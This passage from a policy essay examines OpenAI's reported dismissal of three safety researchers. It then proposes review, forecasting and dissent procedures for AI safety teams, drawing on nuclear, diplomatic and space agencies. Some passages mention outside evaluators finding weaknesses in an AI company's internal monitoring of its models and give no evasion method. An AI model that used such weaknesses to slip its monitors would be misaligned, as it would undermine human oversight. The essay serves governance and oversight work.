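The two sides agree on more than the tone of the dispute suggests. Both say they want outside evaluators and monitorable models. None of OpenAI's published statements denies that Korbak's job included talking to METR, and Wang accepts that she opened an email meant for somebody else. Neither the letter nor OpenAI's public statement mentions Signal, which OpenAI told the Journal was not the only reason for the dismissals. The main disagreements are these:

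| Question | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account | Evidence that would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Were the rules clear? | OpenAI was still developing policies for the Hugging Face investigation | The policies were clear | Written policies with dates, and any instructions about METR |
| Did Balesni have permission? | He checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details | The three acted outside established procedures | His messages to managers, and the documents he shared |
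| Why did Wang see the executive's email? | IT left her access in place, and she clicked by accident | No public details | Her requests to IT, and the log of messages she opened |
| Did anyone disclose model designs? | They deny leaking to the press, and Balesni denies sharing company secrets | It reportedly suspected this, but has published no finding | The investigation file, surviving messages and Greenblatt's account |
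| Would OpenAI have dismissed other staff for the same conduct? | The stated reasons were a pretext | Safety concerns played no part | Its treatment of comparable breaches |

The rules may have clearly banned sharing confidential material without approval, even though nobody had yet decided what METR's contact could tell METR. Balesni's account raises a similar problem. He may have removed everything he considered sensitive, but the company may require someone else to make that decision.

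Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. The press had published what looked like secret design details, and most companies would investigate that, whoever they suspected. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have used the dismissals to get rid of outside evaluators, which the three had feared. By late October, it said it was finalising contracts with them. METR reported weaknesses in the internal monitoring system that it and Redwood Research had tested over the summer. This is only modest evidence, because OpenAI had publicly promised access and breaking that promise so soon would have hurt the company.

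OpenAI's explanation counts against it. Korbak says he heard one reason, his communication with METR, while Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. Both accounts could be true if the communication with METR was a minor reason among several, but then it would be odd to tell Korbak only that one.

The leak inquiry could also have been unfair to safety researchers without anyone intending it. Investigators who want to know how details of Astra leaked will naturally start with people who understand the design and often talk to outsiders, and several safety researchers do both as part of their job. Once investigators have read someone's phone, they may find breaches unrelated to the leak. If half of OpenAI's staff discuss work on Signal (the real figure isn't public), finding such chats on these phones mostly reflects the company's choice of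 whose phones to check.

OpenAI's treatment of other employees is therefore especially important, but the best-known precedent doesn't help much. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that in 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi wrote that Aschenbrenner had removed the confidential information first, and that OpenAI objected only to a line about planning for human-level AI in 2027–2028.

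This could mean that OpenAI has enforced a strict rule for years, in which case Korbak, Wang and Balesni had some warning. It could also mean that OpenAI has twice used leaks as an excuse to remove safety researchers. Both men dismissed in 2024 had worked on safety, so their cases fit either explanation. OpenAI's response to a similar breach by a salesperson or an executive would be better evidence.

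A third possibility is that the researchers shared more than OpenAI allowed, honestly thought they had permission, and lost their jobs when leadership became stricter after the leak. In that case, nobody would have to be lying, but Korbak, Wang and Balesni would still have a reasonable complaint about the process. OpenAI usually describes them as a group, but misusing an inbox has little in common with talking to METR, so one dismissal could be justified while another is not.

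Part of the letter helps OpenAI. The three write that until the dismissals they could "raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that the company encouraged them to draw on independent experts. People who have just lost their jobs have little reason to flatter their employer, so this is good evidence that they had felt free to speak. It also raises the question of why a company that had tolerated their disagreement would suddenly punish it. Perhaps the disagreement became more damaging to the company once it concerned Astra. But the three also had a reason to praise the old culture, since they were asking OpenAI to restore it. Wang also wrote on X that they were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances".

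The public evidence doesn't establish either retaliation or a serious breach. As of 23 October, the press had reported no lawsuit, independent finding or new staff policy. A lawsuit might lead to disclosure of the investigation file, but a court would apply its own legal tests for retaliation.

### How unclear rules silence colleagues

Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, its other safety researchers have to work out what the three did wrong. They know that three colleagues talked to outside safety organisations and lost their jobs. If they can't see the violations, the safest response is to talk to outsiders less.

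An unclear rule can do more harm than a strict one. Suppose a researcher can choose how frankly to talk to an outside evaluator, on a scale from 0 to 100, and each point makes the evaluation one point more useful. If the company dismisses anyone who goes beyond 70, the researcher can safely go to 70. If instead nobody knows the limit, and it is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 100, the average limit is still 70, but a researcher who goes to 70 has a 50% chance of dismissal.

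If losing the job is as bad as losing 100 points, going to 70 is worth 70 − 50 = 20 and stopping at 40 is worth 40, so the researcher stops at 40. The evaluator would learn more with a clear limit of 50, even though that is stricter than the average of the unclear limit.

The same caution can spread to conversations inside the company. Wang thinks the message to remaining staff is that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". She is not neutral, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But the company could reduce the risk without revealing secrets by telling staff what kind of conduct led to the dismissals, such as using an unapproved app or sending documents without permission.

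OpenAI still needs to enforce confidentiality. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals came weeks after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. Safety work also produces information that would be dangerous to leak. For example, the weaknesses METR found in OpenAI's monitoring could have helped someone evade it before the company fixed them. OpenAI told METR that it had patched those affecting systems in use, but METR had not checked this. Leaks can also harm safety work directly, as the three say The Information's article harmed theirs.

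Exempting safety researchers from these rules would probably backfire. Managers who couldn't trust them with secrets would show them less, which would make the researchers worse at finding problems. Before talking to METR, researchers need to know which topics are allowed, which app to use and who can approve an exception.

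## Writing review and promotion rules that do not punish warnings

Even with clearer rules about talking to outsiders, safety researchers would still face ordinary performance reviews, where a warning can lower a rating without anybody breaking a rule. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for companies that build the most advanced models, includes a measure on healthy risk culture. According to ASIS International, the measure's examples include giving staff the incentives and independence to assess risks without bias. Companies still have to work out how to apply this in performance reviews, and the most useful evidence comes from intelligence analysts, volunteer forecasters, drug reviewers and bank loan officers.

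### Rating the reasoning instead of the conclusion

Intelligence analysts also tell powerful people things they may not want to hear, and it may become clear late or never whether they were right. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025) describes judging their work by whether it met professional standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision maker. He finds all three tests imperfect. For a safety team, influence on decision makers is the worst basis for pay, because the decision makers are often the people who want the launch.

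Professional standards are a better place to start. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list those that the US Director of National Intelligence set for analysts in 2007, which include describing how reliable sources are, separating evidence from assumptions, and explaining any change from earlier judgements. A rater can check these without knowing whether a model is dangerous. A researcher who writes that the tests cannot rule out a danger gets credit for showing where the tests were weak, and a colleague who finds the model safe gets the same credit for equally careful work.

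Clear criteria also leave less room for a manager's sympathies to affect ratings. In Golman and Bhatia's model (*Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, 2012), managers want to rate accurately but feel worse about rating someone too low than too high, so they add a margin when they can't see performance clearly. In one numerical example, the average employee is a 50 and the margin is 5.1 points. If a manager added that margin only for people they liked, a favourite whose work looked like a 52 would get the same rating as a less popular colleague whose work looked like a 60. The margin shrinks as performance becomes easier to see.

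Raters should also separate a researcher's estimate of a risk from their view of how much risk is acceptable. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three analysts who are equally good at spotting countries that are building nuclear weapons. One raises the alarm on slight evidence, another only when nearly certain, and the third is in between. Rewarding or punishing alarms would change how often the analysts raise them, but not how well they distinguish countries that are building weapons from those that aren't. A manager who calls a researcher "too cautious" should therefore have to say whether the researcher's probability was wrong or the researcher wanted more safety than leadership did. The second is a disagreement about policy and should not affect the rating.

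Standards of reasoning can become a ritual in which analysts focus on looking rigorous. Reviewers may also miss errors because they all think alike or fear someone senior. A safety team with this problem will produce longer and more similar reports, each with a routine section on limitations, and almost everyone will score well. The clearest sign is that repeating the tests reveals as many mistakes in the highly rated reports as in the others.

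### Scoring forecasts

A company can also check whether researchers' predictions come true. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true probability estimate.

Suppose a researcher believes that a serious incident has a 30% chance of happening within six months, and leadership would prefer to hear 5%:

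| Reported probability | Loss if the incident happens | Loss if it doesn't | Expected loss, given a 30% belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.2125 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.2725 |

A researcher who believes 30% but reports 5% adds 0.0625 to their expected penalty, so any reward for agreement worth more than that on the same scale gives them a reason to report the lower figure. The added penalty is always the square of the gap between belief and report, so a small concession, such as moving from 30% to 25%, adds only 0.0025. If the forecast score decides a tenth of the bonus and the manager's impression decides the rest, the reward for agreement doesn't have to be large to outweigh the penalty.

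*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared judging forecasters on accuracy with judging them on reasoning. For ten months, 1,850 volunteers forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. Some were judged on accuracy, some on reasoning and some on both equally. When each group's forecasts were averaged, the accuracy group scored 0.139, the mixed group 0.149 and the reasoning group 0.165 on the scale used here, which halves the paper's scores and on which lower is better. But people judged on reasoning wrote explanations that did more to improve other forecasters' predictions, so a company that wants its researchers to learn from each other has a reason to use both methods. The volunteers had no boss trying to meet a launch date, so the experiment can't show how well either method works under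 pressure to agree.

Forecast scores are nearly useless for rare disasters. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year, a researcher who always says 2% loses 0.0004 in each year without a catastrophe, while one who always says 0% loses nothing. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 82%, and in that case the researcher who said 0% has the better record.

Scoring forecasts works even worse when a warning prevents the disaster. If a researcher says 30%, the company fixes the flaw and nothing happens, the researcher loses 0.09 under squared-error scoring. A colleague who said 5% loses 0.0025, so the researcher who gave the useful warning has 36 times the loss. Tetlock and Mellers call such forecasts self-negating prophecies, and their example is the much-debated fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Asking for the probability of an incident "if we launch without the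 fix" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can score the answer once the company has made the fix.

The method suits questions that a test will settle within weeks or months, whatever leadership decides about the launch. For example:

- Will outside testers get past the new filter within 100 hours of trying?
- If a second team repeats the hacking test with better tools, will the model's score rise by more than 10 points?
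- Will the monitoring system miss more than 5% of the attacks planted next month?

Everyone should answer the same questions, chosen by someone other than the forecasters. Otherwise people can improve their scores by picking easy ones, such as whether it will rain on a summer day in Phoenix. Tetlock and Mellers caution that people who forecast common events well may not be the best at forecasting rare ones, so a good score on filter tests is weak evidence about someone's judgement of catastrophes. Forecast scores may be most valuable as private feedback. The National Academies note that experts who get no orderly feedback tend to become overconfident.

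### Choosing the raters

A rater should not report to anyone responsible for the launch. In an experiment, Chang and colleagues removed the author's identity and the probability from each written explanation, then had about 11 trained forecasters who were not competing with the authors rate it. An AI company could similarly remove the author's name and conclusion from a risk report and ask two or three researchers from other teams to rate it, although in a small field they may recognise the author or guess the conclusion from the evidence.

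A rater's own pay can also bias an honest review. Cole, Kanz and Klapper found that experienced loan officers judged the same loans significantly less risky when their pay scheme was more permissive. They concluded that the incentives had distorted the officers' beliefs as well as their decisions. A rater with a bonus tied to the release might therefore sincerely think that a warning was poorly argued.

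Outside raters see only the finished report, so they may reward good writing and fail to notice that the researcher skipped an obvious test. If their scores rise with length and polish, or if two raters rarely agree about the same report, the company learns little from their scores.

Close colleagues know more about how somebody works, but they may be friends, or rivals for the same promotion. *Relational Contracts with Subjective Peer Evaluations*, by Deb, Li and Mukherjee, models a firm with two workers who each report privately on the other. In the best contract, a bad report lowers a worker's pay only when the team's result is also the worst possible. In the basic version, a worker's report never affects their own pay, because if it did, a worker who had been lazy might also gain by lying about a colleague.

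For a safety team, this suggests using colleagues' comments mostly for feedback and as a reason to look more closely at someone's work. A company should be especially wary of paying colleagues to agree. Deb and colleagues found a case for rewarding workers whose reports match, but only if their observations match when both work hard. In a safety team, reports may match because everyone knows who has upset the product managers. If someone's peer ratings fall soon after an unpopular finding, and nobody can point to a change in their work, the ratings are probably measuring popularity.

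### Collecting assessments before leadership speaks

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty. Some expected to remain anonymous, and others expected to justify their answers to a liberal, a conservative or somebody whose views they didn't know. People who knew the listener's politics shifted their answers towards the listener's views, while people who didn't know thought more critically about their own position. But once people had committed to an answer, expecting to defend it made them concentrate on arguments in its favour.

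Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. The kind that helps requires people to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, without pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

Researchers could therefore submit written estimates and reasons before any manager has commented, and nobody would read them until all are in. They should be free to revise their estimates afterwards if they explain what changed their minds, because a researcher who feels bound by a first estimate may just defend it. The company should also collect the assessments before it sets a launch date, or everyone will be able to guess which answer it prefers.

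The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made a similar change in 2007, when its expert panels on new drugs and devices switched from voting one after another to voting all at once. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimate that about half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes went the other way, and that they did so in 9% of votes under the old system. Temporary members were more likely to do this than regular ones.

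Chan and Markou, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, studied 563 panel meetings and found that the share of unanimous votes fell from 45% to 26% after the change. Discussions also covered more varied topics, and members put more of their questions to each other, perhaps because they could no longer wait to see how colleagues voted. Among approved drugs, withdrawals for safety or efficacy reasons fell from 8.6% to 3.4%. Among those approved without the FDA's most serious kind of warning label, the share that later needed one fell from 32.6% to 8.8%. Only the fall in new warnings was statistically significant, and other changes over the same years may have contributed. But panels had not simply become more cautious, since they recommended 72% of the drugs they evaluated, up from 67%.

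Simultaneous voting doesn't remove every social influence. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined one FDA panel and found that members who spoke later were more often in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. A safety team can reduce this influence by collecting estimates both before and after the discussion. If the first estimates already cluster around the result leadership hopes for, researchers probably knew what that result was.

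### Making pay depend less on the rating

Tetlock and Mellers explain that the more luck affects measured results, the more employees will prefer a fixed salary to a bonus. Luck plays a very large part in whether a risk estimate looks right a year later. A big bonus would also increase the temptation to distort ratings, a temptation Prendergast and Topel described.

A company could pay all safety researchers at the same level the same salary and equity grant, with exceptions only for serious failings. It could also guarantee each researcher's pay and vesting for a set period, perhaps two years, even if leadership dissolves their team. These terms protect researchers against a manager's displeasure, but not against a fall in the value of the company's shares.

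Guaranteeing pay or job security also has risks. Tetlock and Mellers cite evidence that more independent central banks manage unemployment and inflation better, but they worry that intelligence analysts with the job security of tenured professors would start writing only for each other. Safety researchers with guaranteed pay might likewise study whatever interests them and neglect the model the company plans to release next month.

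Flat pay within each level can also move all the competition to promotions. If the next level pays 40% more, a promotion committee has as much power over researchers as a bonus committee would. Managers may also use computing time and interesting projects to reward people they like. A company should suspect these problems if equally paid researchers have very unequal access to models, or if the people it promotes are mostly those who helped launches go smoothly.

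### Telling assessors that someone will take over

Researchers with secure pay may still be reluctant to admit that their own earlier work was wrong. A study of a multinational bank's lending in Argentina suggests that knowing a successor is coming helps. Each loan officer there recommended loans to firms and rated how likely those firms were to repay, so a bad rating could make the officer's earlier recommendation look foolish. Because the bank recommended that an officer handle a firm for no more than three years, officers could predict roughly when a colleague would take over.

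Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, followed 100 bank officers and 1,248 firms. At the end of an officer's second year with a firm, a rating of 2 predicted no more defaults than a rating of 1, the safest, after allowing for other banks' ratings of the same firms. At the end of the third year, the difference in default rates was 28 percentage points, and the officers' ratings were no longer too optimistic. The ratings changed even when the officer stayed, so the prospect of a successor was enough to change them. Computer-calculated ratings, which did not use the officer's judgement, showed no such change.

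The officers had good reason to worry about their careers. Those who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage 15% fewer firms. But when a successor revealed the bad news instead, the damage to the previous officer's career was two to four times as great. The successor's career did not suffer if the downgrade came within six months of taking over.

The argument for rotation applies most directly to researchers who designed a safeguard or approved an earlier model, because rotation gives them a reason to report its weaknesses before somebody else does. A researcher who only tests other people's models has less to hide, so rotation will probably do less to make their reports candid.

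Rotation can also make work worse. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) studied loans that an Indian bank made to farmers who kept no accounts. Loans that officers made in the six months before an expected move were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, and those from the last month were 22% more likely. The bank couldn't tell whether the old officer had chosen badly or the new one had failed to follow up, so neither officer had much reason to take care.

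A safety team should therefore rotate assessors only if the assessors keep the code, prompts and test logs that a successor needs to repeat their work. Even then, the successor will take time to learn the job, so some overlap is worth paying for. If the quality of tests drops in the months before each handover, the company has the same problem as the Indian bank.

### Deciding appeals

A researcher who disputes a rating needs to be able to appeal to someone who can change both the rating and the resulting pay, and who doesn't report to the manager who set the rating. Otherwise, appeals can become a formality, as they may have been at the firms in Prendergast and Topel's paper that never overturned a supervisor's decision. The person deciding the appeal should see the work itself as well as the manager's summary. Since many people won't complain, the company could also automatically review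 any rating that drops within a year after the researcher gives a dissenting assessment.

Some appeals will have to wait until the facts are known. Tetlock and Mellers argue that measuring accuracy can encourage dissenters, because the organisation can later compensate them for career damage caused by an unpopular position. A company could let researchers reopen an old rating when new evidence appears, and pay them what they would have earned. This would work for a disputed filter test, but seldom for a warning about a disaster that the company then prevented.

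An appeal process is probably failing if nobody uses it, or if people who win their appeals tend to leave soon afterwards. A large number of appeals more likely means that the original criteria are unclear.

### Staged dissent, weak performers and what managers know

Rules that protect dissent may encourage people to stage it to improve their reputation, as in Chen and Ishida's model. A promotion committee that admired disagreement would add to the temptation. The remedy is to give no credit for disagreeing. Raters who can't see a study's conclusion can't reward it for dissenting, and forecast scores penalise overstating a risk as much as understating it. Under the Brier score, a researcher who believes a risk is 5% but reports 30% expects to lose an extra 0.0625, the same as one who believes 30% but reports 5%.

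A weak performer who expects a bad review might also file a contradicting assessment to gain protection. Even if later ratings are checked, the manager can justify a bad one by pointing to poor work from before the assessment or to problems that outside raters also found. Some weak performers will still keep their jobs longer than they should. For a safety team, this is probably less harmful than losing a correct warning, but the team will eventually become bad if the company never dismisses anyone from it.

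The loss of managers' knowledge is harder to fix. A manager knows who spent a weekend repairing a colleague's test, who ignores agreed deadlines and who is careless with secrets, but outside raters see little of this. Managers should be able to give raters this information, but as dated examples instead of an overall impression. A rater told only that someone is "difficult to work with" can't tell whether that person shouts at colleagues or kept asking about the same broken filter.

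### A specimen of review criteria

The following is an illustration, not any company's policy.

- Two raters from outside the product reporting line score each major assessment, with the author's name and conclusion removed where possible.
- The raters ask whether the author separated results from assumptions, looked for evidence against the conclusion, explained what the tests could have missed, and left records that let a colleague repeat the work.
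- The conclusion and its effect on a launch date count neither for nor against the author.
- The manager supplies dated examples of reliability, help to colleagues and care with confidential information.
- Colleagues' comments may prompt a closer look at someone's work but can't lower their pay on their own.
- Forecast scores cover only shared questions that tests will settle within six months. They count for at most a tenth of the rating.
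- Candidates for promotion describe a case in which they found an error in their own earlier assessment and say what they did about it.
- If a rating falls within 12 months of a contradicting assessment, a reviewer outside the reporting line examines the evidence before the rating affects pay.

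## Recording and deciding internal disagreements

Fair review criteria can protect the rating of a researcher who opposes a launch, but somebody still has to decide whether the researcher is right. If that happens only in meetings, people will have no record of who argued what beyond their own memories. Three US government agencies have used formal procedures to handle internal disagreements for decades, and a company can learn a good deal from them, including some problems to avoid.

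### The nuclear, diplomatic and space agencies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US nuclear plants, has two procedures for staff disagreements. Employees who disagree with a draft document can file a "non-concurrence" while colleagues are still reviewing it. Once the agency has taken a position, they can file a differing professional opinion, which a panel of experts examines. Staff filed 28 of these opinions between 2004 and 2014, according to NRC (2014), and the agency had decided 24 of them. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) puts the combined total for both procedures at about ten cases a year or fewer.

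The State Department's Dissent Channel lets diplomats send a message opposing a foreign policy to the Secretary of State's Policy Planning Staff. It dates from the Vietnam War. In 1970, after department employees signed a protest against the invasion of Cambodia, President Richard Nixon telephoned a senior official at night and demanded that he fire them. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) reports that the signers kept their jobs, and that in February 1971 the department gave its officers the right to submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty". The channel followed in 1972. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) reports that it received more than 250 messages in its first three decades, with a low of two in 2000.

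NASA's system came out of two accidents. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, engineers at the company that built its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold because rubber seals might fail. NASA officials objected, the company's managers withdrew the advice, and seven astronauts died. A presidential commission found that the people who made the final launch decision had not known that the engineers were opposed.

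In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers had asked for pictures of the wing, and managers had refused. The accident board found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe. The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule.

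NASA now separates the managers who run a project from the engineering, safety and medical authorities who check it. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a formal dissent. After a formal dissent, the two sides write up the dispute together and take it to the next level of management, and if necessary to the head of the agency.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still break off the tank. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two officials chose not to fight the decision, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, but they wrote their objections on the certificate declaring Discovery ready to fly. The case shows that senior people can record a "no" on the release document and keep working together, though Discovery's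 safe return doesn't show that Griffin was right.

### From the written objection to the board

The NRC's form is a good model for the first step. Under the rules in NRC (2023), employees have to describe the position they dispute, their own view, what could happen if the agency ignores it, and the alternatives. They also rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. They can prepare this during working hours. An AI company could add the name of the model, the decision at stake, and the test result that would change the employee's mind.

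Before starting its review, the panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks the author to agree to it. This prevents the panel from spending weeks on a weaker objection than the one the author made. The NRC also tells panels to ignore the author's qualifications and possible motives. This is a sensible answer to the problem in Morris's model, where listeners discount a warning because they suspect its author always warns.

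At the NRC, a panel advises on a dissent, but the director of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally decides it. The panel normally has three members, including one from a list that the dissenter can supply. The dissenter's immediate supervisor and that supervisor's boss can't chair it, no member should have authority over the dissenter, and people who helped form the disputed position should stay off it if possible. An AI company that copied the NRC's rule on who decides would let the head of product decide objections to product launches.

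A better adjudicator would be a senior scientist whose pay doesn't depend on releases and whom the board appoints for a fixed term before any dispute arises. The adjudicator would decide the technical question, such as whether the tests support the claim that a safeguard works. Leadership could still accept a risk, but it would have to do so openly and could not claim there was no risk.

Deadlines have been the weakest part of the government systems. NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), a report by a review panel, found that the agency often missed its time limits. By 2023 the agency allowed itself 135 working days, about six months, for an opinion and another 77 for an appeal. The State Department's rules normally give it 30 to 60 working days to reply to a dissent. On 13 July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul used the department's dissent channel to warn that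 Afghanistan's government could soon collapse. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later said he had read and answered the message. Kabul fell about a month after it was sent, so a reply within the normal limit could have come too late.

In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for opinions to between 11 and 21 working days, and for non-concurrences to between 11 and 15. Staff assigned to a case now work on nothing else until they finish it. In two trials, both of them non-concurrences, the agency took an average of 7.5 working days, compared with 59 in the past. Two cases are not many, and Nuclear News reports no trial of the new limits for opinions, which had been much slower. Still, a timetable like the following, which is only an illustration, looks feasible for an AI company:

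| Working day | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The researcher files the objection |
| 2 | The adjudicator rules on whether the release should wait |
| 3 | The panel and the researcher agree on a summary of the issues |
| 8 | The panel reports |
| 10 | The adjudicator decides and gives reasons |
| 12 | Last day for the researcher or leadership to appeal |
| 17 | The board's safety committee decides the appeal |

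If the adjudicator misses the day 10 deadline, the case should go straight to the board and the release should wait, because otherwise leadership could win by not answering.

The reply to the researcher has to address each point in the agreed summary. When the State Department set up its dissent channel, the head of its Open Forum, a staff group, objected that the draft procedures didn't require anyone to act on dissents, according to *The Foreign Service Journal*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stronger rule. An FDA manager who decides against the recommendation on a dissent must write a memo explaining why, according to *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a review for the NRC. A good reply would also specify what new evidence would reopen the question.

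NRC employees have 15 working days to appeal, either to the agency's top manager or to the commissioners who head it. The equivalent at an AI company is the board, and the researcher needs to reach it before the release. Anthropic's directors normally see comments on a Risk Report only after two executives have made the decision, so the company would have to change that order for disputed cases. The appeal body's power should also be hard to take away. In *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members*, Heckman (2026) reports that the Trump administration recently limited the authority of a board that reviews dismissals and other penalties at the State Department, asserting that the Secretary of State has the final say. Putting the right of appeal in the board's own rules would make it harder for a chief executive to limit it.

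The company should keep the objection, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal with the release documents. The NRC keeps such files for 30 years. When a disputed document goes to the commissioners, the file goes with it, so they have the objection before they approve a recommendation. The agency also sets dates for any follow-up work and tells the person who objected when it is finished. An AI company could also review old objections every year and mark each as right, wrong or still open.

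### What AI companies promise their staff

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. It forbids retaliation and includes a hotline for anonymous reports. OpenAI also promises to track and investigate possible breaches of its *Preparedness Framework*.

Anthropic's channel is for breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In version 2.2, from May 2025, anonymous reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or could go to the board if they were about that officer. The current version improves on this by changing who receives reports, because the officer is also one of the two people who decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. To its credit, Anthropic published a few of its own lapses in October 2024, including a set of evaluations it had finished three days late, but readers could not tell whether an employee had reported any of them.

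Under Google's general code of conduct, which prohibits retaliation, Google DeepMind's staff can raise concerns with their manager, human resources, the ethics and compliance team, or a helpline. Google doesn't appear to have published a separate procedure for disputes about the safety of a model, so outsiders can't tell how a researcher would bring an objection to the forum that approves launches.

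None of the three companies appears to publish how many concerns its staff raise, how long it takes to answer them, or how often those concerns change a decision. The NRC has published at least some of these figures, and it releases many case files. A yearly count would not reveal any trade secrets, although AI companies have more of them to protect than the NRC does.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous internal reporting channel. Developers must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. This schedule is too slow for a disagreement about a launch that is two weeks away.

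The companies' channels are mostly built for reporting broken rules, so a researcher who thinks a test was too easy needs something closer to the NRC's panel, with experts who can judge whether the test was good enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could do some of this, but it would often be judging an objection to its own recommendation.

### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

Some organisations try to ensure disagreement by assigning someone to argue against the plan. This protects the critic, since nobody can blame them for doing an assigned job, but it also seems to make the criticism less useful.

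In two studies published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared group members who seemed to believe a minority view with members known to be playing devil's advocate. In one study, groups with the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. The researchers tried three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion the group didn't know, one who disagreed with the assigned position, and one who agreed with it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. So even sincere criticism may have less effect if the group sees the critic as playing a role.

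The other study suggests a reason. After hearing a devil's advocate, people thought of more arguments for what they already believed. They may have felt that they had considered the other side, even though they never had to wonder why a sensible colleague disagreed with them.

An assigned critic may still be better than none. Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments in 1990 and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than simply following an expert's recommendation. In 2002 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that both real and assigned dissent made groups less inclined to seek only information that supported their first choice, but that real dissent worked better.

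These were short experiments, and no one's promotion was at stake. In a real company, sincere dissenters may keep quiet, so a manager may have to choose between a devil's advocate and no objection. But it would be worth first asking whether anyone on the team already has doubts, and giving that person a week to develop them. A company also shouldn't treat a devil's advocate's presentation as an answer to a researcher's written objection, because the presenter may have picked an argument that was easy to rebut.

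### Being heard without changing anything

Employees may be able to file an objection, meet a panel and receive a written reply without the decision ever changing. The 2002 review panel read all 47 cases that NRC staff had filed since 1994. It recommended awards for two people whose filings had changed and improved regulatory decisions. It also found that six others had already received adequate recognition, so filings may have changed more than two decisions. Even an exact count would be hard to interpret, because most objections to a competent agency's decisions may be wrong.

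The number of filings is no easier to interpret. Harrison's interviewees agreed that it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, and that the NRC would keep its procedures even if no filing ever changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. The principle is decent, but AI researchers who saw a hundred hearings change no decisions would reasonably stop filing. The people who run the system may not notice this problem. Harrison found that employees who had filed worried mostly about whether the procedures worked, while the managers who decided cases worried mostly about how much effort the procedures took.

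The result can be frustrating, as a case at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona shows. An emergency diesel generator exploded there in December 2016. The NRC's licence let the reactor run for ten days without it, but the agency extended this to 21 days and then to 62. Troy Pruett, an NRC manager who oversaw inspectors at the plant, filed two opinions arguing that the extensions went against the agency's rules and practice.

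The panel made 18 observations, many of which supported Pruett. For example, it noted that under NRC guidance, staff were not supposed to review requests for more than 14 days, and that the agency had refused a very similar request from another plant in 2015. Yet most of the panel concluded that the approvals were acceptable. Lochbaum (2017) wrote in *NRC's Decision Making* that he could not fathom how the panel had reached this conclusion, and pointed out that management had chosen all but one of its members.

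Lochbaum worked for an advocacy group that often criticised the NRC, and the majority may have been right, since an agency can break its procedures and still correctly judge that the risk is small. But the panel would have been more convincing if it had addressed separately whether the NRC followed its procedures and whether the risk was small. It also reported in June 2017, months after the 62 days were over, so even a decision entirely in Pruett's favour could not have affected the reactor's operation.

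State Department dissents may have a slower effect. The Foreign Service Journal argues that strong dissents have influenced how leaders later thought about the same problem, even when they changed nothing at the time. An AI company might similarly reject an objection to one model but use it to design better tests for the next. This is a benefit if the first model does no serious harm.

### Reprisals, and why anonymity fails in small teams

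Under NRC rules, performance appraisals must not count use of the procedure against an employee, but the agency has struggled to reassure its staff. NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes a staff study of reprisals that describes a 2010 audit of non-concurrences. In several cases, an employee's rating fell in the period right after filing, although the auditors could not establish that the filing was the cause. In a 2015 survey, about a third of employees thought that the procedures hurt careers, and about half didn't know.

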